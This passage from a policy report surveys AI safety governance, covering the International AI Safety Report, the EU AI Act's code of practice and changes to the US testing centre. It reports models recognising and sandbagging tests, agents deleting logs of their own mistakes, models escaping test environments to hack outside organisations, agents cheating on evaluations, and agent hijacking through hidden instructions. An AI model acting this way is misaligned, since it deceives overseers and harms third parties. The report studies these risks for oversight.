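At Bletchley, governments also commissioned what a statement to the UK Parliament called a "State of the Science" report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, and its second edition came out about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than 30 writers drafted that edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and a combined draft then went to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations.

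The panel gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. The writers' discretion probably explains why the report has a separate chapter on loss of control, even though the governments that commissioned it had stopped mentioning the subject in summit declarations.

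Governments still have some influence over the report. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, and governments choose whether to take part. The published list of countries that nominated experts for the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States.

Bengio and colleagues also made the second edition narrower than the first, restricting it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, leaving these to other assessments, including one by a new UN scientific panel. The British institute had stopped working on bias a year earlier. The report and the institute both kept control concerns in their frontier work, but only the report named a body that might take over the topics it dropped.

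### Loss of control as a malfunction

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both reliability problems and loss of control. Systemic risks are the effects of widespread use on jobs and on people's ability to think and act for themselves.

The part on reliability covers ordinary near-term safety problems. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. Agents are riskier because they act without waiting for a person to check each step, so nobody may be able to intervene before a mistake does damage. The suggested remedies include testing agents in restricted environments and monitoring their use of outside tools. The chapter on loss of control also discusses monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

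Grouping loss of control with ordinary reliability failures makes it look like an engineering problem. A minister who already accepts that software fails can take the risk seriously without believing that machines will become conscious or evil. The grouping also favours the view that near-term and long-term risks lie on a continuum. Bengio and colleagues still distinguish the two kinds of failure, since a chatbot that invents a drug dosage isn't undermining anyone's oversight.

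The report's grouping of risks is awkward in places. The chapter on loss of control includes the case of a person who deliberately instructs an AI system to escape human control. That system would be working as instructed, so the case belongs at least as much under malicious use. Passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising, is covered partly under systemic risks. One study cited there found that clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. The AI hadn't malfunctioned, but if it did, those clinicians would be less able to notice. An official who read only the malfunctions chapter would miss this risk.

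The definition isn't entirely settled either. The chapter has replaced the 2025 wording about "no clear path" to regaining control, but the executive summary, the part most ministers are likely to read, still uses it.

### How the report words disagreement

Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider loss of control "implausible", while others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it could be so severe. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. They give no probability and don't say how many experts are on each side.

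These two positions are closer than they look. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could belong to the second group, and might agree with a member of the first about almost everything except what to do. The wording is fair to both groups and avoids false precision, but it doesn't indicate how large each group is. That limits its help to an official with a budget, who would act differently if the sceptics were a tenth of the field than if they were nine tenths.

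Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence instead of polling experts. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. Three team members independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the laboratory. The team concluded that the evidence made loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence that doesn't translate into a probability.

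Uuk and colleagues rated self-replication, the danger named in the Hiroshima code, only "speculative" because the two available studies disagreed. They rated situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". This seems to contradict Bengio and colleagues, who report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as situational awareness. A model may recognise a test because it memorised similar ones, and Uuk and colleagues did not want to count that as self-knowledge. The distinction hardly matters to a safety tester if the model behaves differently during tests in either case.

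The 19 studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, so the grades are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even better studies may never provide the strongest evidence about the most dangerous behaviour, because no responsible researcher would let a model try to escape onto the real internet to see whether it could. The British institute's accident in July 2026 came uncomfortably close to such an experiment.

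### The network of institutes

The network began with the leaders' statement of intent at Seoul. The UK Government announced that ten countries and the EU would link their publicly backed institutes to speed up the science of AI safety. The leaders listed steps the institutes might take, including sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together. They gave the network no power over companies and qualified most of the steps with "may" or "as appropriate".

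The institutes formally launched their network in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", which had already been removed from the names of the British and American institutes. The new name describes a method but doesn't specify what the members measure, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about AI's dangers to stay in. It has been slow to catch on, and Uuk and colleagues were still using the old name in October 2026.

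The network's first three joint tests were mostly about reliability and misuse. In the first, institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models for general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to invent facts not in a text it was given. In the second, they checked whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages. In the third, they tested whether agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

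Language is a sensible subject for an international body, because an institute in London could easily miss that a bank's agent might protect customers' details in English but reveal them in Swahili. Ministers at Seoul had asked for test methods that took linguistic diversity into account, but they had also named deception and the evasion of oversight, which none of the three exercises set out to test for. Uuk and colleagues recommend that governments prioritise tests of deceptive behaviour, which produced the most robust evidence in their review.

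Joint tests of this kind would be harder to arrange. They are most useful on the strongest models before release, but companies let only a few institutes examine those models, under voluntary agreements. Governments that agreed on a test for deception would therefore still need a company's permission to run it.

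## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine a company's most capable AI models without the company's consent. The power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in all 27 member states and also covers AI in hiring, schools and border control. Lawmakers set separate duties for AI systems in high-risk uses, enforced mostly by national authorities, and for the most capable general-purpose models, enforced by the Commission's AI Office. The EU's earlier guidelines had covered both concerns in one document.

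### Fallback plans and a disputed passage

The Commission's high-level expert group on AI, 52 people from companies, universities and civil society, published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. One of the guidelines' seven requirements, technical robustness and safety, is close to what engineers mean by near-term safety. It covers resistance to attack, accuracy, reproducible results and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. A system might switch from a statistical method to a rule-based one, or ask a human operator before it continues. DARPA's taxiing aircraft used much the same design.

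The draft that the group released for comment in December 2018 also had a section on longer-term concerns, such as artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group wrote that such outcomes might be very unlikely but could do severe harm, so they should be reassessed regularly. It also said the section had proved highly controversial among its own members.

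The final text kept the call for regular assessment but dropped the sentence that weighed small probabilities against great harm. The examples moved to a footnote, which added that many people thought them unrealistic. None of the seven requirements refers to the passage. The group deferred the control problem much as the White House did in 2016, except that the White House assigned a subcommittee to watch for milestones.

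Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, described the dispute in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the final text came out. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, had spent months drafting "red lines", things nobody should do with AI in Europe. These included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. Metzinger wrote that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing "red lines" altogether, and the items became "critical concerns". Metzinger concluded that the guidelines ignored long-term risks.

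That is an exaggeration, since the passage survived in a weaker form. Metzinger was also on the losing side, and he blames commercial interests for what may partly have been an honest disagreement about whether general AI was realistic. Nor does his story show near-term concerns winning at the expense of long-term ones, since weapons and citizen scoring, which were present or near-present dangers in 2019, lost their red lines too. The members who objected seem to have disliked prohibitions of any kind. Five years later, the AI Act banned certain kinds of social scoring but not AI that people can't control.

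### Duties for high-risk uses

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, banned a few practices and left most software alone. High-risk systems fell between these two groups. Some were used in listed areas, including biometrics, education, employment, migration and access to essential services. Others were safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

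Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. The system must also withstand errors and faults, for which the law suggests backup or fail-safe plans, as the expert group did. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must guard against feedback loops, in which the system learns from its own biased outputs.

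The rules on human oversight require that a competent person be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Lawmakers also wanted overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. This concern with automation bias addresses a small-scale version of passive loss of control, and it appears in the part of the law about ordinary products. Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the stop-button rule assumes that the system won't work against the person pressing the button.

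Providers must report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaking laws that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, so a hiring program that illegally discriminates could trigger a report even if no one is injured.

These rules would mostly not cover the Tesla crashes, because the EU has separate approval laws for cars. The AI Act only requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing new rules for cars.

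### How general-purpose models entered the law

The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose, which left a gap for language models, since a company can use the same model to write poems or rank job applicants. France proposed covering such models in 2022. The release of ChatGPT then made the gap hard to ignore, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for foundation models to its own version of the act.

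In a joint paper late that year, which Kraus quotes, France, Germany and Italy argued instead for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". Their opposition nearly ended the negotiations. Under the compromise of December 2023, all providers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright, and those whose models pose systemic risk have further duties. The three governments got a code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with these binding rules.

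Systemic risk, in the law's definition, is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread on a large scale through the products built on them. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetical operations to train it. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes out just above the line:

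6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25.

The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its capability. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, it would fall below the threshold. Lawmakers anticipated this, so the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. A company whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it doesn't belong in the class.

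Providers in this class must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Loss of control appears in recital 110, not in the articles that impose these duties. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation but create no duties. Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves or train other models.

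The negotiators took the quoted phrase word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had agreed about five weeks before the December compromise. This is one of the few cases where official language can be traced from a summit into a law. It is less clear whether the negotiators would have covered control risks without the declaration, since Parliament had already asked for rules on the same models.

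### Five steps for loss of control

The code of practice took up the recital, which might otherwise have had little effect. The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. The work took nine months, according to a statement by the chairs of the safety chapter in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission published the code in July 2025. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems".

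A company that signs the code must first identify the risks its model might pose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the company must do this for each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. Its list of risks can include major accidents and harm to democratic processes. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. A company must therefore consider loss of control even if it concludes that its model poses little risk of it.

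Stix and colleagues note that the code's definition of loss of control doesn't imply that the loss is irreversible. An agent that ignored shutdown commands for a few hours could therefore count. This broader definition is probably better for a regulator, because one limited to permanent loss would cover only cases where it is too late to intervene.

To find the sources of a risk, the company considers what its model can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has. The code's list of tendencies includes deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals, but also unreliability. The separation in the AI Act is less complete here than it looks, because a model that merely fails often can contribute to a systemic risk.

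In the second step, analysis, the company gathers outside research, tests the model, works out how harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. For example, testers might run a coding agent 100 times and find that it never carries out a forbidden task without its monitor noticing. They can then be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 per cent, because with no successes in *n* independent runs the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. To get below 1 per cent, they need about 300 runs with no successes. Even then, the estimate is unreliable if the model recognises the test and holds back, so under the code, companies should also guard against underestimating what a model can do.

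Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define risk tiers in advance, usually by capability, say which tier would be too high, and leave a safety margin for measurement error. In the coding example, it might set the limit at 1 per cent and refuse to proceed unless the rate measured in tests is below 0.5 per cent. The weakest part of the code is that each company chooses these numbers itself. The AI Office can object to them, but a company that is more tolerant of risk can start with looser ones. Ministers at the Seoul summit had hoped to agree on common thresholds but never did.

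If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it and repeat the assessment. It could filter the training data, restrict who can use the model, withhold tools from it, or monitor what it does. If the company can't make the risk acceptable, it must not go ahead. The code's security measures also matter for loss of control, because the code treats a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company, or to sabotage its work, as a kind of insider threat, like a dishonest employee.

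Finally, before putting a model on the market, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report on the risks it found and what it did about them, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. After release, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. California has since passed a law with its own incident-reporting duties.

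By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral also signed, despite its co-founder's earlier warnings. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. A company that refuses still has to meet the duties and find another way to show the Commission that it does.

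### One model, two sets of duties

Suppose a developer trains a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A software company builds it into a program that ranks job applicants, and a public hospital buys the program to hire nurses. All three have duties under the AI Act.

| Organisation | Main duties | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control; report incidents to the AI Office; give the software company technical documentation | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
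| Software company | Accuracy, robustness, logging and a way to stop the program; report incidents to a national authority | December 2027 |
| Hospital | Assign trained overseers; monitor the program; tell applicants about it; assess its effect on fundamental rights | December 2027 |

If the program marks down applicants with career breaks, most of whom are women, the software company is mainly at fault because its tests should have caught the bias. The hospital's overseer should also have noticed the pattern. The model's developer didn't have to test it on nurses' CVs. The developer must consider threats to fundamental rights, but only as a systemic risk, on a scale far beyond one hospital.

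A harder case is a model that behaves more fairly when its input looks like a test. The developer is supposed to look for this behaviour because it bears on loss of control. But it would also make the software company's accuracy figures wrong, and the company can't inspect the model's weights to find out why. Meeting the near-term duties therefore depends on how well the developer has done its work on control.

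Suppose the software company turns the program into an agent that can email applicants, and the agent deletes log entries that record its own mistakes. The software company is responsible for the logs, and a model that hides evidence from its overseers should worry the developer. The AI Act would cover the design of the log, and the code would call for the risk to be reassessed. But possibly neither the software company nor the developer would have to report the deletions, because a serious incident under either set of rules generally requires actual harm or a security breach, so a regulator might never hear about the clearest early warning in the example.

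Further training rarely shifts responsibility for the model to the company that does it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the software company would normally become a model provider only if its training used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, which is far more than a hiring program needs. If the model's developer sold the hiring program, it would have both sets of duties. The AI Office already had a role in supervising companies that make both a model and a system built on it, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 expanded the office's enforcement role.

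### Sixteen more months

Those amendments also changed the order in which the rules apply. The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both in a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. Its *Timeline* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, delays of 16 and 12 months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that employment, education, migration and essential services all fall under the earlier date. The package did not change the main dates for general-purpose models. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been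 able to enforce them since August 2026, though models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU now enforces rules on loss of control, which many experts consider speculative, at least 16 months before rules on biased hiring software, which is a documented problem. This order doesn't necessarily show that concern about advanced AI pushed present harms aside. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the official explanation is partly that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules began. A provider can't easily prove that its program is accurate enough when nobody has agreed on how to measure accuracy for that use.

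The high-risk rules also depend on authorities in 27 countries. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, cites a European Parliament briefing that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact points for market supervision, which were due by August 2025. The rules for general-purpose models were quicker to start because they needed one office, a short list of companies and a code of a few dozen pages.

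Unready standards don't fully explain the delay to the high-risk rules. Kraus describes pressure to loosen the law that began well before the package. In the first half of 2025, the Swedish prime minister called for a pause, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. A government that badly wanted the rules on time could have pressed harder for the standards. But the pressure was mostly about cost and competitiveness, and companies also disliked the rules for frontier models.

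The package delayed the rules on testing and oversight of high-risk systems, which are near-term safety duties in the stricter sense, but other protections against present harms went ahead. It added a ban on AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Rules on telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake began in August, on schedule.

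### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with €40 billion in yearly sales, 3 per cent would be €1.2 billion.

The AI Office has a small staff for its powers. When a member of the European Parliament asked about its technical capacity, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that 40 people worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk and colleagues advise the office to give loss of control attention in proportion to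 the evidence, without diverting resources from better-documented risks. They add that tests of persuasion and self-replication can also serve work on misuse, which would help a team this small.

Two incidents that summer, separate from the British institute's, were the first test of the powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively.

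Official language changed quickly. In 2019 the Commission's own experts put general AI in a footnote. The release announcing the new powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, listed loss of control among the systemic risks and mentioned "AI acting outside human control" as a recent public concern. On 11 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said providers should "get their advanced models under control" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

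The actions so far have been milder. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen told the panel the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

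OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it sought more information, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. This question extends well beyond the two break-ins to whether oversight will keep working.

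Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was studying the replies. It had not yet fined anyone over the incidents or ordered a recall.

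Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, which an investigation would have to address. The law exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the law defines these as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in hardly fits that definition. The Commission's better argument may be that the companies failed to assess and reduce risks during internal research. The code supports this argument because signatories agree that evaluation applies to a model's entire life cycle, but the code is voluntary and a court would look first at the law.

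The AI Act's exemption for AI that is not yet on sale makes sense for hiring software, which can't reject anyone until an employer uses it. It is much less suited to loss of control, because a capable model can do harm from inside the laboratory before anyone sells it. Lawmakers wrote separate duties for the most capable models but put them in a law designed mainly to regulate products once they go on sale.

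## The US federal testing centre and its changes of name and purpose

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act, so its federal testing centre usually sees a company's model before release only if the company agrees. The centre is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

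The centre got new names at around the same time as new presidents, mandates and managers, so the effect of the wording is hard to isolate. But some of the biggest changes in its work came while its name stayed the same.

### Evading control, in a definition

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Its main category was the "dual-use foundation model", defined as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be so.

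The order gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws automatically, enabling powerful cyberattacks. It might also permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two mainly concern misuse, but the third is the control problem, which Biden wrote into a legal definition two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

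Biden attached legal duties to the definition using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers had to report their training runs, how they protected their models' weights and the results of safety tests, including any on self-replication. The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

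Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, and the Commerce Department set it up within NIST. The order had not created it. In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies.

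Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They examined the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. In the American cyber tests, o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model. Neither exercise had a separate category for deception or evading oversight. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute's draft guidance for developers, also dealt with the first two dangers in Biden's definition and largely passed over the third.

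This was probably because testers could adapt existing hacking competitions and biology exams, but in 2024 nobody had a well-established test for whether a model would deceive its overseers.

### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST had already published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, at the direction of Congress. The framework is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

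Suppose a hospital wants a program that warns of sepsis. It governs the risk by deciding who is responsible for the program. It maps the risk by working out which patients the program will cover and what happens when a warning is wrong. It measures the risk by counting missed cases and false alarms, including among patients unlike those in the training data. It manages the risk by deciding whether to use the program, monitoring its performance and giving someone the authority to switch it off. NIST wants evidence that a system can "fail safely", especially when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge.

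All of this is near-term safety, and it assumes that a system won't resist being switched off. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, as Biden's order had requested. It lists twelve risks, including invented facts and help with biological weapons, but not loss of control. The closest risk on the list concerns how people interact with AI. It includes trusting AI too much, which is similar to what Bengio later called passive loss of control. A company could therefore follow the whole profile without checking whether its model hides things from its overseers.

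The framework never depended on Biden's order and has outlasted it. In 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but did not object to the material on reliability.

### "Demonstrable risks"

Three days after taking office, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute and complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security".

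Lutnick told the renamed centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also keep making voluntary agreements with companies, examine foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour, and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

"Demonstrable" seems to exclude speculative dangers, but it is hard to say which ones. It can't mean harm that has already happened, because no terrorist was known to have built a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. If it means risks a laboratory can test for, then self-replication and deliberate underperformance should qualify, since the British institute was testing for both. Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as", which left room for these risks. The instruction probably set priorities for staff more than it forbade anything.

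The centre's published work supports this reading. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, its staff published research on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. New attacks raised the success rate from 11 per cent to 81 per cent. In September the renamed centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for hijacking. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. The centre had kept the method after its change of name, but was now using it to compare American products with Chinese ones.

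In December 2025 the centre published examples of agents cheating on its tests, for instance by looking up the answers online. Lutnick had not listed cheating among the risks, but the examples showed that it was demonstrable. Cheating matters for the control problem because overseers rely on test results.

### Control research in the Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Most of it is about building data centres, removing regulations and exporting American technology, but one passage recommends investing in research on interpretability (what happens inside a model), control (how to keep a system within set limits) and robustness (here mainly withstanding attack).

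Officials gave a practical reason for this research. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. That makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. They recommended a programme led by DARPA, with the testing centre and the National Science Foundation as partners. They also wanted the next national research plan, which was to replace the 2016 plan and its updates, to prioritise these subjects.

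Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could accept this reasoning, because it treats control as something the military needs before it can buy more AI. Its weakness is that a buyer may lose interest in control once a system seems dependable enough, just when a researcher worried about deception would want to examine the system more closely.

Two other passages in the plan cover evaluations. One describes them as a way to measure performance and reliability. NIST would publish guidelines for agencies to test AI for their own purposes, and the centre would host meetings at least twice a year for people to compare results. In the other passage, the centre would lead tests of frontier models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Officials separated reliability from frontier risks, much as the EU did, but they listed control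 under research and left it out of both sets of tests. They provided no funding for any of this. A year later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarised the plan as a call for "examining and removing onerous regulations".

Congress showed more interest in the long term. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study systems more advanced than any that exist, including general AI, and consider what rivals are doing and how the department should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report is due by the end of January 2027. In 2016 the White House gave a subcommittee the similar job of watching for general AI, but its charter lasted little more than a year. The new committee's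 work is required by law and has a deadline, but it covers only the military.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is mainly about AI and hacking. Politico had published a nearly identical draft on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). In the order's first section, Trump attributes American leadership in AI to talent and light regulation, and adds that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

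Section 2, on defending computers, gives agencies 30 days to prioritize the security of military, intelligence and civilian government systems, and to help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get better tools. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. If several companies' models find the same flaw in a widely used program, the clearinghouse is supposed to confirm it, avoid duplicated work and decide which repairs are most urgent.

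Section 3 sets the rules on frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified process to measure how good models are at cyber operations, and its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

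Access would last for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those other partners. If a company planned to give a model to a bank and an electricity supplier on 1 March, officials could have it from 30 January. There is no minimum, so an offer of one afternoon would also fit the wording. The last clause rules out reading any of the section as authority for mandatory licensing or for requiring permission before release.

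Under Section 4, the attorney general is to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This suits cases where a criminal uses AI as a tool. It is less clear how it would apply to a company whose model breaks into someone else's network during a test, as OpenAI's did the following month, because American computer-fraud law generally requires intent. Section 5 makes everything subject to available funds. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

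The order does not mention loss of control, deception, self-replication or biological weapons. It does not name the testing centre either, though officials must consult NIST's director. A model that solved most of the NSA's hacking tasks would be a covered frontier model, but one that solved few and regularly concealed its mistakes from its users would not. Hacking skill has some bearing on control, since a skilled model is better able to get out of a test network, but a benchmark of that skill does not show whether a model would try to escape.

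| Text | Cyberattacks | Biological or chemical weapons | Evading human control | Companies' part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Named | Named | Named | Compulsory reports on training and tests |
| Lutnick's instructions, 2025 | Named | Named | Not named | Voluntary agreements |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Named, and the only test | Not named | Not named | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |

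The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. It warns that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers stay out, the definition is narrow or the review is too short. It also sees a risk in collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems, which hostile hackers might target.

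Federal policy was still partly compulsory under the security frame. The same analysts note that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which might give companies a reason to volunteer. The White House also addressed control. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national-security agencies to use AI that was steerable and controllable. That instruction applied to the systems the government itself used, while the scheme for other models measured their hacking ability.

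### Why the government stopped saying "AI"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

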